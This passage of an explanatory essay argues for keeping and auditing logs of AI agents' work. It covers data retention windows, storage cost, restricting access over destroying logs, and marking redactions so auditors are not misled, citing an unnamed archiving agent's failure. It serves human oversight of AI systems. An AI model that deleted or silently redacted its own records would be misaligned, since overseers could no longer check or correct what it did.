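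The initial retention period has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI under which the company normally stored nothing. These arrangements protect customers' privacy, but if no one notices a failure until the third month, there may be no record left to investigate unless the customer kept a copy.

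Storage space is a weaker reason to delete text. The token IDs for even the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed would take only about 52 megabytes. Screenshots and copies of a database before and after each action take far more, and even small logs add up for a provider with millions of users. But a company with a few agents doing important work can easily store what they wrote.

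Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict who can read a log than to destroy it. But when access is restricted, the public has to rely on investigators it can't check. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to publish unflattering findings, and that regulators with access to the logs may lack the expertise to analyse them. They suggest releasing part of the data publicly, or reporting regularly on trends in incidents.

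A carefully redacted log can keep some of its value as evidence. Nian and colleagues mention cryptographic commitments, which let a company withhold an entry and later prove that the entry hasn't changed. The redacted log should also mark where something is missing. If the company removed the archiving agent's question to the user without leaving a mark, an auditor would conclude that the agent never asked.
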